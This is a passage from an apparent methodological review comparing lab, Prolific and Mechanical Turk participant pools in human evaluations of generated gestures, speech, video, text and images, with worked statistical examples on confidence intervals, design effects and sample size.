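The overlapping confidence intervals for agreement don't show that the pools had the same level of agreement, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant. Suppose that one pool has an ICC of 0.30, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.40, and another has an ICC of 0.45, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.55. The intervals overlap, but the difference is 0.15 and its margin of error is only about 0.14, because errors in two independent estimates partly cancel out. The interval for the difference therefore excludes zero. To compare two pools, a researcher has to calculate that interval.

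Jonell and colleagues also report a power of 0.95 for the preference test, which they calculated after seeing the data. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a particular size, so the 0.95 means little without that size, which the paper doesn't state. The researchers must have assumed a larger difference than the one they observed, because a chi-squared of 0.54 with two degrees of freedom corresponds to a power of only about 9%.

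A confidence interval gives a better idea of what the experiment could show. Take two pools with 360 judgements each, and suppose that half of the votes in each go to "No PCA". If all of the judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two shares would be:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 360 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 360) = 0.037

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±7 percentage points. Even if the two pools gave the same result, the true difference between them could plausibly be up to 7 points in either direction.

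This is too optimistic, because the 360 judgements came from only 24 people. A participant who likes lively movement will tend to choose the livelier video again and again, so their fifteenth answer adds less information than a first answer from someone new. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (judgements per person - 1) × within-person correlation

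The within-person correlation is 0 if two answers from the same person are no more alike than answers from two different people, and 1 if each person always gives the same answer. Jonell and colleagues don't report it. Assuming a value of 0.1 for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4. The 360 judgements are then worth about as much as 150 independent ones, and the interval widens by the square root of 2.4, to about ±11 points. Other assumptions give other results:

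| Assumed within-person correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgements per pool | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 360 | ±7 points |
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 212 | ±10 points |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 150 | ±11 points |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 95 | ±14 points |

The interval would be slightly narrower if one version had won clearly. With 70% of the votes for "No PCA" in both pools and a correlation of 0.1, it would be about ±10 points. Differences between video pairs matter less for this comparison because all three pools drew on the same 28 stretches of speech.

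An interval of ±11 points is wide enough to include the effect of half a pool clicking at random, which would turn a 70% preference into 60%. The attention checks make that much random clicking very unlikely in this experiment, but they can't rule out a real difference in taste of the same size, because people with unusual preferences pass attention checks as easily as anyone else.

By the same formula, doubling the number of participants would improve the design far more than doubling the number of questions, without tiring people with a longer task. If each pool's 24 participants had judged 30 pairs each instead of 15, the pool would have supplied 720 judgements, but at a correlation of 0.1 these would be equivalent to only about 185 independent ones. Recruiting 48 people to judge 15 pairs each would also give 720 judgements, equivalent to about 300 independent ones. To show that two pools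 agree, a researcher would also have to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and then run an equivalence test against that margin.

### How far the result extends

The experiment gives good grounds for believing that well-paid, carefully screened online workers can stay attentive during a short gesture test. It also makes it unlikely that the choice of pool has a very large effect, at least when people judge how human-like two versions of a model look. That may be enough information for a laboratory choosing between a clearly better and a clearly worse model.

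Jonell and colleagues advise some caution, mainly because of how they paid participants. Their university did not allow them to pay lab participants in cash, so they gave them a cinema voucher and paid online participants roughly its value in money. More than half of the online payment was a bonus for completing the study "successfully", a term the researchers kept vague to avoid revealing the attention checks. They told lab participants that they could lose the voucher if they did badly, although everyone would have received it. All three groups therefore had an unusually strong reason to pay attention, and the researchers acknowledge that the differences in payment could have affected the results.

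Two of the researchers later summarised the work less cautiously. Kucherenko (2021), in *Developing and evaluating co-speech gesture-synthesis models for embodied conversational agents*, writes that online and offline participants are equally attentive "provided that they are well paid". The experiment couldn't show whether pay mattered, because it had no poorly paid group. Jonell (2022), in *Scalable Methods for Developing Interlocutor-aware Embodied Conversational Agents*, says the comparison showed no difference between the lab and crowdsourcing, although failing to detect a difference doesn't show that none exists.

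The result is also limited to judgements of human-likeness, which participants made while hearing the speech. Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* that the GENEA Challenges, a series of large comparisons of gesture models, removed the sound from such tests because speech can improperly influence the ratings. Some participants may therefore have judged partly how well the gestures fitted the words. The speech was in English, so this could have depended on how well each person understood it, and the lab group in Stockholm came from 16 countries.

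Answers to questions about meaning might well differ more between the pools. Kucherenko and colleagues asked three annotators to mark which of 50 clips contained gestures linked to what the speaker was saying, first for a version of the model that used the transcript and then for one that didn't. The annotators marked 2, 21 and 9 clips for the first version, and 0, 9 and 4 for the second. All three marked more clips for the first version, but their counts differed so much that a comparison of small groups on this question could easily show a difference by chance.

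Researchers can't fill these gaps by comparing old Mechanical Turk studies with newer Prolific ones. *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (Nagy, Voss et al., 2025) reviewed 26 recent papers on gesture models and found that only 19 of the 325 possible pairs of models had been compared directly. The papers also used different questions, answer formats and virtual characters, from stick figures to realistic people. If two of these studies disagree about a model, the participant pool is only one of many possible reasons. The 2020 result may also be weak evidence about later Mechanical Turk samples, given the data quality problems Kay (2025) describes in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*.

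Large gesture studies now recruit on Prolific, and their methods address some weaknesses of the 2020 experiment. The supplement to *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (2026) describes a test in which 336 participants judged realism and another in which 311 judged how well gestures fit speech. All spoke English as their first language and earned about £12.60 an hour. The attention checks told participants which answer to choose, as in the experiment by Jonell and colleagues. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for how well the gestures fit the speech by repeatedly resampling whole participants, keeping each person's answers together. This accounts for the correlation between one person's answers without anyone having to guess its size.

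The models in these tests are also much closer in quality. Participants voted on the realism of seven models and real human motion, and the researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Six of the eight had ratings between 1056 and 1118, so the highest of the six would win only about 59% of the votes against the lowest. A difference of a few percentage points between pools could therefore change the order of the models, and an experiment with 24 people per pool had little chance of detecting one that small.

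## Do the pools agree when people rate generated speech and processed video?

Researchers have compared participant pools more thoroughly for speech and video than for gestures. Online participants usually rank systems in much the same order as laboratory listeners, but their scores can be quite different. In some tests on Mechanical Turk, the score gaps between better and worse systems almost disappeared, so a researcher could have concluded that two voices were equally good when other listeners heard a clear difference.

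### Experts, Prolific and Mechanical Turk

*Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (Lechler, Moradi and Balic, 2025) compares expert listeners, Prolific participants and Mechanical Turk workers on the same listening test. The test used 40 clean recordings of English speech, each about six seconds long, processed with four codecs. Two of the codecs, EnCodec and the Webex AI Codec, use neural networks to regenerate speech from a compressed version. The other two, Opus and EVS, use conventional signal processing. Listeners rated the results in a MUSHRA test, which also includes an unlabelled copy of the original recording and a deliberately degraded version.

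The experts worked at Cisco, the researchers' company, and listened through wired headphones in a quiet environment. Each file received only four to six expert ratings. Online participants needed a success rate above 97% and at least 100 completed tasks. They then had to recognise spoken digits in noise and pass a practice question by rating the hidden original highest and the poor version lowest. The researchers later removed anyone who broke basic rules too often, for example by rating the poor version above the original. They ran the whole test twice on each website, several months apart.

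All five tests put the four codecs in the same order. The correlations below compare the average scores for each recording under each codec.

| Tests compared | Correlation of scores | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and Prolific | 0.95 in both runs | 0.91 in both runs |
| Experts and Mechanical Turk | 0.89 and 0.90 | 0.89 in both runs |
| First and second Prolific runs | 0.98 | 0.95 |
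| First and second Mechanical Turk runs | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Prolific participants also gave scores close to the experts' in absolute terms. The Mechanical Turk averages were further away, especially for codecs in the middle of the range. Mechanical Turk ratings clustered near the top of the scale (a ceiling effect), which made it hard to distinguish good codecs from better ones.

Random variation is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement between the Mechanical Turk workers and the experts. The workers' ratings correlated at 0.99 between the two runs, and the same expert ratings correlated at 0.95 with Prolific's, so neither group's ratings were very noisy. The workers apparently scored some recordings differently from the experts in a consistent way, and recruiting more workers would only have measured that difference more precisely.

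Lechler and colleagues found that results also took more responses per item to become stable on Mechanical Turk (about 25) than on Prolific (about 15).

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the platforms. The experts differed from everyone else in training as well as in setting. On Prolific, but not on Mechanical Turk, the researchers admitted only people who gave English as their first language and reported no hearing difficulties or cochlear implants. Both groups took the digit test, which should have caught the worst hearing problems. Language may not explain much either, since the researchers cite an earlier study in which listeners rated codec faults similarly in their own language and in a foreign one. Still, only a comparison with identical filters could separate the effect of the platforms from that of the filters.

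### The same ranking with smaller gaps

These invented scores show how two pools can agree perfectly on a ranking while one of them makes the systems look much more alike.

| System | Pool 1, 0 to 100 | Pool 2, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 |
| B | 70 | 85 |
| C | 60 | 80 |
| D | 50 | 75 |

Each score in pool 2 is half the score in pool 1, plus 50. The correlation between the pools is exactly 1, because halving every score and adding the same number to each doesn't change a correlation. A developer who wants the best system would choose A using either pool's scores. But a developer who will only release a system that scores at least 80 would reject B and C using pool 1's scores and accept them using pool 2's.

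Smaller gaps can also make a real difference harder to distinguish from chance. Suppose that a different person gives each rating, and that a researcher wants an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between two systems at the usual 5% level. The number of ratings required is roughly:

ratings per system = 15.7 × (standard deviation of the ratings / gap between the systems)²

With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 10-point gap between systems requires about 63 ratings of each system, and detecting a 5-point gap requires about 250. The number of ratings needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number.

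This holds only if the ratings vary as much in both pools. People who use only the top half of a scale will probably also differ less from one another. If the standard deviation in pool 2 were 10 points instead of 20, 63 ratings per system would be enough there too. Compression therefore requires more ratings only when the gaps between systems shrink more than the variation does. In the codec test, Mechanical Turk needed 25 responses and Prolific needed 15. That is about 1.7 times as many, much less than a fourfold increase, but Lechler and colleagues were judging when the averages settled, not how well each pool could separate two codecs.

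### Three synthetic voices in three pools

*Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* (Chiang, Huang and Lee, 2023) comes closest to a three-way comparison for generated speech. Listeners rated how natural clips sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. The clips were 50 sentences read by three well-known text-to-speech (TTS) systems, which turn written text into spoken audio, plus a human recording of each sentence. The listeners were Mechanical Turk workers and Prolific participants in the United States, and students on a machine learning course at the researchers' university in Taiwan. The students spoke fluent English, but their first language was Chinese.

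| | Mechanical Turk | Prolific | University students |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech2 | 3.73 | 2.81 | 3.08 |
| Tacotron2 | 3.73 | 3.02 | 3.18 |
| VITS | 3.79 | 3.12 | 3.46 |
| Human recording | 3.87 | 4.12 | 3.76 |
| Number of listeners | 90 | 9 | 90 |

Prolific participants and students ranked the three systems in the same order, but Mechanical Turk workers' ratings of the systems did not differ significantly. The workers rated the human recordings only 0.14 points above the worst system, compared with 0.68 points among the students and 1.31 on Prolific.

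The gap between the best and worst systems was about a fifth as large on Mechanical Turk as on Prolific, while the ratings varied only slightly less. By the formula above, a researcher would need nearly 20 times as many ratings to detect the gap on Mechanical Turk as on Prolific. This assumes that the 0.06-point gap on Mechanical Turk reflects a real preference among the workers.

The agreement between Prolific and the students is limited evidence because the Prolific results came from only nine people, who each rated all 200 clips. When Chiang and colleagues later repeated the question on Prolific with only native English speakers, Tacotron2 scored 3.23 and VITS 3.14, reversing the order of the top two systems. The gap between synthetic and human speech was still large, at 0.73 points or more. The contrast with Mechanical Turk on this gap is therefore more reliable than the exact order of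 the systems.

Some Mechanical Turk workers could hear the differences. When Chiang and colleagues repeated the test with workers in the United Kingdom, the three systems scored 2.64, 2.87 and 3.17 and the human recordings scored 3.71, the same order as in the other two pools. They also asked 90 workers to pick the more natural clip in ten pairs, each with one human and one synthetic recording. More than half showed no consistent preference for the human voice, even though all 90 had an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 1,000 approved HITs.

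The researchers then gave the rating test only to the 29 workers who had picked the human recording at least eight times out of ten. FastSpeech2 scored 3.17, Tacotron2 3.51, VITS 3.96 and the human recordings 4.16, and all differences between the three systems were significant. Selecting people who preferred human speech almost guaranteed the human recordings a high score, but it did not determine the order of the three synthetic voices. The usual approval filters had evidently failed to identify these listeners.

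Chiang and colleagues decline to say which ranking is correct. They mainly complain that readers usually can't tell how researchers recruited their listeners. Of 80 papers on synthetic speech from a major conference in 2022, 62 did not name the recruitment platform. Eleven of the others used Mechanical Turk and two used Prolific.

### Earlier comparisons with laboratories

Researchers had already seen high correlations alongside large differences in score. *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing* (Naderi and Cutler, 2020) compared online ratings with published laboratory ratings. The recordings contained 12 combinations of background noise and distorted speech, added to cover the whole range from bad to excellent. Online participants rated the speech, the noise and the overall quality from 1 to 5, and each combination received about 86 valid ratings.

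| What participants rated | Correlation with the laboratory | Typical difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.925 | 0.73 |
| Background noise | 0.984 | 0.51 |
| Overall quality | 0.974 | 0.33 |

The typical difference here is the root-mean-square error, calculated by squaring the difference between the two average scores for each combination, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

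Even the smallest of these differences is large compared with the gaps between competing systems. Naderi and Cutler used the same online method to judge a 2021 competition for noise-suppression software. The best entry scored 3.78 for overall quality and the fifth-best 3.48, a gap of 0.30 points. If one laboratory had tested the winner and online participants had tested the fifth entry, the difference in method alone could have hidden the winner's lead or doubled it. The competition's own ranking was fairly secure because the same kind of participants rated every entry, and each entry received about 2,600 ratings.

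Some differences between a laboratory and an online pool are regular enough to correct. Naderi, Zequeira Jiménez and colleagues (2020), in *Towards speech quality assessment using a crowdsourcing approach*, repeated a British laboratory test of telephone speech with Mechanical Turk workers in the US. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.98, but the workers were more generous, and the typical difference was 0.48 points. A straight line fitted the relationship well:

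laboratory score = 0.88 × Mechanical Turk score − 0.05

A score of 4.0 on Mechanical Turk corresponded to about 3.5 in the laboratory. Converting the scores reduced the typical difference to 0.17 points. A researcher can work out this conversion only if both groups have rated some of the same clips. In this test, the gaps between good and bad speech were slightly wider on Mechanical Turk than in the laboratory, so workers there did not always compress the scale.

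The researchers screened these workers strictly, and 133 of the 327 people who took the entry test failed its hearing check. After conversion, only one of 48 types of degraded speech differed from the laboratory by more than half a point. Similar experiments with looser screening on two other platforms, Clickworker and Microworkers, produced six such differences out of 50 and nine out of 72. Naderi, Zequeira Jiménez and colleagues think, plausibly, that the stricter screening helped. But the Mechanical Turk experiment also collected about twice as many ratings for each type of speech and used different recordings, so screening may explain only part of the closer agreement.

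The one remaining difference was that Mechanical Turk workers rated very quiet speech lower than laboratory listeners did. The likely reason is that the laboratory had fixed the playback volume, whereas the workers set their own before the test began.

Online participants can disagree with experts about qualities that the experts don't agree on themselves. *Multi-dimensional Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing* (2023) compared ratings from experts and Mechanical Turk workers for speech that nine AI models had processed to clean it up. The two groups agreed well on most qualities but not on coloration (an unnatural tone) or reverberation (echo). The experts also disagreed among themselves about these two, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of only about 0.26, so their ratings are a poor standard for judging the Mechanical Turk workers on those qualities.

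### From laboratory screens to laptops

Video studies show the same pattern. Naderi and Cutler (2022), in *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment*, had Mechanical Turk workers rate high-definition clips that already had laboratory ratings. The workers' average scores for individual clips correlated at about 0.95 with the laboratory's. In five repeat runs of one test, scores averaged by type of damage typically differed from the laboratory's by 0.58 to 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and by 0.21 to 0.33 points after a linear conversion.

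In a run with every check in place, workers rated 16% of the clips significantly differently from how laboratory participants did. Half of these were heavily compressed clips of two types. The laboratory participants had watched on a 40-inch screen, while the workers mostly had screens of 11 to 24 inches. Naderi and Cutler suspect that compression faults were harder to see on the smaller screens. When the researchers left out the attention-check clips, the proportion rose to 29%.

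Ratings from people who passed the checks correlated at 0.96 with the laboratory's, compared with 0.57 for people who failed a question with a known answer and 0.29 for those who kept choosing the same rating. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the first group supplied about 104 ratings per clip and the other two only 17 and 6. An average of six ratings would correlate less well than an average of 104 even if everyone had been careful.

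### What cheating and remote desktops do to video ratings

In 2025, Naderi and Cutler compared Mechanical Turk and Prolific using videos of people talking to a camera. The researchers damaged the videos in 72 ways, including blurring, compression and freezing, and participants rated each damaged clip against the original on a scale from -3 to +3. The videos were real recordings, so the results apply to AI-generated video only by inference.

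In the study where they caught workers judging clips by file size, Naderi and Cutler compressed 40 clips at three settings, two of which should leave no visible damage. Mechanical Turk workers compared the compressed clips with the originals, and Naderi and Cutler analysed the ratings with different sets of gold questions. The workers who judged by file size had a large effect on the results.

| Gold questions | No loss of quality | Compressed, no visible damage expected | More heavily compressed |
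|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.74 | -1.60 | -1.62 |
| Original set | -0.02 | -1.92 | -2.01 |
| New set, file size not a clue | +0.02 | -0.09 | -0.19 |

With the original questions, workers appeared to find clips in the middle column almost two points worse than the original clips, although a careful viewer should have seen no difference. With the new questions, the effect almost vanished. Judging by file size pushed the averages strongly in one direction, whereas random answers would have pulled them towards zero. The original questions even made the problem slightly worse, probably because people who looked at file sizes passed them easily. The new questions screened out 38.8% of submissions, and the remaining workers answered a second, hidden set of gold questions correctly 97.5% of the time.

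Remote desktops cause problems even when participants are honest. When the connection recompresses the video, it can add faults, hide the ones being tested, or skip frames.

To measure the effect, Naderi and Cutler ran a test with 46 Mechanical Turk workers, 67% of whom used a remote desktop. They had already removed unreliable submissions from both groups.

| Type of damage | Versions tested | Versions that remote-desktop users rated significantly differently |
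|---|---|---|
| Blurring | 7 | 6 |
| Frozen frames | 9 | 5 |
| Image compression and resizing together | 25 | 11 |
| Video compression | 6 | 2 |
| Resizing | 5 | 1 |
| Image compression | 10 | 1 |

That is 26 differences in 62 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about three. People on remote desktops noticed blur but found it less serious, perhaps because the connection had also softened the original. Remote connections could affect comparisons of AI-generated video too. If a connection skips frames, it could make one model's smooth gestures look jerky and hide the jerkiness of another's.

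Remote desktops were common on Mechanical Turk. Naderi and Cutler followed 1,834 workers, all supposedly in the US, through more than 69,000 video sessions over six months, and detected a remote desktop at least once for 68% of them. In a similar study of 3,180 people on Prolific, the figure was 3%. Repeated participation could inflate the Mechanical Turk figure, because a worker who takes part dozens of times has more chances to be caught. But the share was almost the same in the single test of 46 workers, so repeated participation can't explain much of the gap between the platforms.

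People often use these connections to get around location restrictions, which matters for speech tests that rely on location to find native speakers. *Phrase-Localized Language-Contrastive Guidance* (2026), which presents a method for controlling accents in synthetic speech, recruited Mechanical Turk workers from English-speaking regions and asked some of them which of two clips had the more native English accent. Anyone connecting from elsewhere might have judged accents quite differently. False locations might also help explain why supposedly American workers heard so little difference between the three synthetic voices in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, though nobody has tested this.

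### How well the platforms agree after screening

Naderi and Cutler developed two ways to detect remote desktops. The first uses a signal that browsers pass to a web page when the computer has switched off unnecessary visual effects, as it normally does during a remote session. Users can defeat this by changing their settings. The second, which doesn't rely on those settings, counts skipped frames during playback and asks the participant to compare two frozen clips with undamaged versions. When this second check classified someone as having a normal connection, it was right 86% of the time, but it wrongly flagged about a third of the people with normal connections.

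Using the new gold questions and remote-desktop checks, the researchers ran the same video test five times on each platform, with different people each time. On Mechanical Turk, they invited workers they already knew didn't use remote desktops. On Prolific, they required US residence, at least 500 submissions and an approval rate of at least 98%, to match their Mechanical Turk criteria.

| | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
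|---|---|---|
| Average participants per run | 21 | 157 |
| Agreement between participants | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between runs, by clip | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Correlation between runs, by type and level of damage | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Scores from the two platforms correlated at 0.94 by clip and 0.96 by type and level of damage. This close agreement suggests that much of Mechanical Turk's bad reputation in video tests came from people researchers could identify and exclude. But such strict screening left few workers, and Naderi and Cutler found far more eligible people on Prolific.

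A small difference between the platforms remained. When ratings were grouped by type and level of damage, each platform's results matched its own repeat results at 0.99 but the other platform's at only 0.96, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. Part of it was over frozen frames, which Prolific participants rated significantly lower than Mechanical Turk workers did. Naderi and Cutler leave the cause open. Some remote-desktop users may have escaped detection, and workers with unreliable connections may have assumed that a freeze was their own computer's fault and ignored it. Better instructions could help only with the second problem.

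### Differences within a single pool

Changing the test can matter as much as changing the pool. Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Comparative Study of Subjective Video Quality Assessment Test Methods in Crowdsourcing*, recruited only on Prolific and used two rating formats to find the data rate above which a video call's picture stops improving. In one, participants rated single clips from 1 to 5, with the originals hidden among them. In the other, they compared each clip directly with its original. For 1080p video, this rate was about 8,000 kilobits per second with single ratings and about 4,900 with comparisons. For 720p video, it was about 2,700 with single ratings and about 4,600 with comparisons.

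They then ran a preference test on five pairs of settings that mattered most for the decision. With good-quality originals, the comparison ratings led to the same conclusion as the preference test for all five pairs, while the single ratings did so for only two. Single ratings took about half the time and money to collect, but participants used less of the scale.

The reference points in a listening test can have a similar effect. *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025), a follow-up to the codec study, used Prolific to test a version of MUSHRA in which listeners rate one system at a time next to the original recording and a degraded copy. When the degraded copy was very bad, the codec Stablecodec scored below another codec, ESC, and a repeat test gave the same result. When the degraded copy was somewhat better, Stablecodec scored above ESC. The researchers couldn't explain the change. In the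 same experiment, ratings from 1 to 5 failed to separate neighbouring high-quality codecs because most scores were close to the top. The ceiling effect can therefore also appear on Prolific if the systems are good enough and the scale is coarse.

Lechler and Balić also found that about six responses per file were enough to estimate a codec's average across 100 files, although they suggest about 15 for studies that need more precision. The number of participants a study needs from a pool therefore depends partly on how many files it tests per system.

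The wording of the instructions can matter just as much. Chiang and colleagues gave four groups of Prolific participants the same clips with different instructions. When listeners rated distortion, VITS scored 3.98 and came first among the synthetic voices by a wide margin. When they rated naturalness and were told to consider fluency, intonation, distortion and noise, it scored 2.95 and narrowly came last. The groups were small, which may explain some of the changes in order but is unlikely to explain a difference of a full point.

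A larger experiment on Prolific shows the effect of the question more reliably. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) had 455 people compare six commercial speech systems in pairs. A randomly assigned half chose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and the rest chose the one they would prefer to talk to. Rime's system had an estimated 68% chance of being chosen over an average system on the first question and 49% on the second. For Google's system, the estimates were 33% and 49%. Both groups came from the same platform, passed the same filters and heard the same clips.

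## Does the choice of pool matter for generated text and images?

No published study appears to have given the same test of generated text or images to in-lab, Prolific and Mechanical Turk participants. The closest is the speech experiment by Chiang and colleagues. Studies of text and images have mostly compared crowd workers with experts or trained raters, which mixes the effect of the pool with that of expertise. If an English teacher and a Mechanical Turk worker disagree about a story, the teacher may know more about writing or have had more practice at the task, or the worker may not have read the story.

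### Workers and teachers judge the same stories

For *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) took 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a story a user had written in response. They generated stories for the same prompts with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and cut every story to 150 words or fewer. Three people rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and how enjoyable it was.

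The Mechanical Turk workers were in English-speaking countries and had at least 1,000 approved HITs and an approval rate above 90%. Some rated only human-written stories, in a test the researchers ran on three different days. Others rated only GPT-2 stories. A third group rated both stories for each prompt side by side. Three English teachers rated all the human stories and then, a week later, all the GPT-2 stories. The table shows how much higher the human stories scored on average.

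| | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, separate tests (range over three days) | -0.08 to +0.06 | +0.10 to +0.29 | +0.02 to +0.27 | -0.05 to +0.31 |
| Workers, side by side | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.79 | +0.49 |
| Teachers, a week apart | -0.06 | +0.65 | +1.28 | +0.73 |

The teachers saw a clear difference between GPT-2's stories and the human-written ones in everything except grammar. The workers who rated the stories separately saw hardly any difference, and their results varied by day. From the third day's ratings alone, a researcher would have concluded that GPT-2 kept to the prompt as well as people did.

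When workers saw both stories together, the gaps grew to about two thirds of the teachers' gaps. The pool and the filters were the same, so much of the original disagreement must have come from the format. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that people who see only incoherent stories become more generous. This was less of a problem for the teachers because the same three people rated both sets. The teachers also had more practice. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, whereas most workers rated only one or two.

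It is unclear how much of the remaining third came from expertise. Three certified teachers hired through Upwork, a freelancing website, also rated the human stories higher on everything except grammar, so the result didn't depend on the researchers' acquaintances. All six teachers worked online with the same interface as the workers, which rules out laboratory supervision as the explanation.

The teachers weren't a perfect standard either. Karpinska and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For the relevance of GPT-2 stories, it was 0.54 among the teachers and 0.10 among the workers who rated those stories separately. For enjoyment, it was close to zero in both groups. Expertise evidently helped raters agree on questions that have something like a right answer, but not on matters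 of taste. Two of the teachers later met to discuss the stories they had disagreed about most, and in about a fifth of cases, one of them now disagreed with their own earlier rating.

A change of participants can also affect how often people report ties. *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024) repeats, with different participants, a Mechanical Turk comparison of the fluency of generated texts. The new participants were less likely to call two texts equally fluent. However, the extra ties in the original study can't safely be attributed to Mechanical Turk. After further tests with a broader range of people and a different definition of fluency, the researchers concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings and that the task itself might be ambiguous.

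### Telling human text from machine text

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers whether passages came from a person or a machine. Unlike a preference test, this task has right answers. Each worker judged five passages of the same type (stories, local news articles or recipes). The machine-written passages came from either GPT-2 or its much larger successor, GPT-3.

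Mechanical Turk workers correctly judged whether text was written by a human or a machine 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. Even with GPT-3, they chose "definitely" human or "definitely" machine in about half of their answers. All of them were in the United States, with an approval rate above 95% and more than 1,000 approved HITs. The researchers had also excluded people who gave copied, vague or irrelevant explanations for their answers.

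Those explanations suggest that many workers were looking for the wrong things. In a sample of 150 explanations from the GPT-3 test, 47% of the points concerned form, such as spelling and style, and only 25% concerned meaning. Workers also disagreed about whether a spelling mistake proved that the writer was a human or a machine.

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training with new workers. Accuracy rose to 52% with written advice, 53% with practice on pairs of texts, and 55% with practice on single texts followed by the answer and an explanation. Only the last improvement was statistically significant, and only when the results for stories, news and recipes were combined.

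Trained raters did better in an earlier study that Clark and colleagues cite, recognising text from another version of GPT-2 71.4% of the time. Gehrmann and colleagues note that these raters worked in person, so they are the closest thing to an in-lab group in this research. Their accuracy cannot be compared directly with that of the Mechanical Turk workers, because the texts and procedure were different. The raters were also both trained and supervised, so either could have helped.

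### Text from current models

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are now far behind the best models, and readers have changed too. Clark and colleagues found that most workers underestimated what a model could write. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might make the opposite mistake and suspect that any tidy paragraph was written by a machine. The 2021 percentages are therefore weak evidence of how well any pool would do today.

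Recent work on newer models doesn't fill the gap. The HUMAINE votes on chatbots came only from Prolific members, so they can't show whether another pool would have ranked the models differently. Human ratings of long texts are also becoming less common. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, used AI models to sort more than 9,000 papers from major language-processing conferences. By their counts, the share of papers on generating long texts that included human evaluation fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. The share that used a language model as the judge appears to have grown.

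In a closer reading of 284 papers from 2024 and 2025, Mei and colleagues found that only about half included their guidelines for raters. Very few included an advance calculation of how many ratings were needed. With so little detail, readers can't tell whether two papers' results differ because of the participants or because of what the participants were asked to do.

The pool may still matter when a language model does most of the judging, because researchers often use human ratings to check how well the model judges. If the raters only skimmed the texts, the model that agrees with them most may be the one that favors surface polish. AI may also have produced some of the supposedly human ratings. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports signs of AI use among 8% of Prolific participants and 83.7% of Mechanical Turk participants in the same short survey.

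### Image ratings on Mechanical Turk

The evidence for images is somewhat more reassuring. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the choice of Mechanical Turk workers affected ratings. Three workers rated each of 100 real photographs and 100 images that Stable Diffusion generated from captions, scoring from 1 to 5 how real the image looked and how well it matched its caption. The researchers repeated this with four sets of worker filters. These are the results for realism.

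| Workers admitted | Median time per image | Agreement (alpha) | Stable Diffusion | Photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 HITs, at least 99% approval | 12 s | 0.11 | 3.81 | 4.78 | 0.97 |
| The same, in English-speaking countries | 16 s | 0.39 | 2.83 | 4.43 | 1.60 |
| The same, plus a short skills test | 20 s | 0.37 | 2.71 | 4.32 | 1.61 |
| Masters | 25 s | 0.53 | 2.65 | 4.58 | 1.93 |

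All four groups rated the photographs as more realistic and better matched to their captions. But the gap in realism was twice as wide among Masters as among workers filtered only by their record. This resembles the pattern for speech, where some Mechanical Turk groups gave good and bad systems more similar ratings. In both cases, a high approval rate was a poor guide to careful work.

The wording of the rating scale mattered about as much as the location filter. In an earlier version of the test, Otani and colleagues used general labels for the five points on the scale. When they replaced these with more specific labels, agreement on realism rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with the same worker requirements.

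Small samples can also make results unreliable. The researchers also collected 60 ratings for each of 26 images and repeatedly drew a few ratings per image at random. In some of these draws, Stable Diffusion beat the photographs on how well the pictures matched their captions. A ranking of four image generators was also unstable with few prompts, and the paper gives the minimum needed as more than 100 in one place and more than 500 in another. A small study on Prolific could therefore contradict a small study on Mechanical Turk by chance alone.

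Large image benchmarks don't show whether the choice of pool matters, because each has tended to use only one. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) used Mechanical Turk Masters, with five people rating each sample. *ImagenHub* (2023) recruited English speakers on Prolific, had each rate 150 to 200 images in one sitting, and rejected those who did badly on images with obvious answers. The two benchmarks also asked raters different questions.

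### Experts and Prolific participants compare images

The most direct evidence about Prolific comes from *PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built an image generator that uses examples of images a user liked and disliked to produce new ones meant to match that user's taste. To compare it with six other methods, they showed participants the user's examples and two new images made from the same prompt, and asked which new image suited the user better.

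Fifteen visual design experts preferred PrefGen to each of its rivals, with win rates above 63%. Fifty Prolific participants then made 900 comparisons and also preferred it to each rival.

| Rival method | PrefGen's win rate on Prolific |
|---|---|
| Bagel | 78.7% |
| EasyRef | 88.0% |
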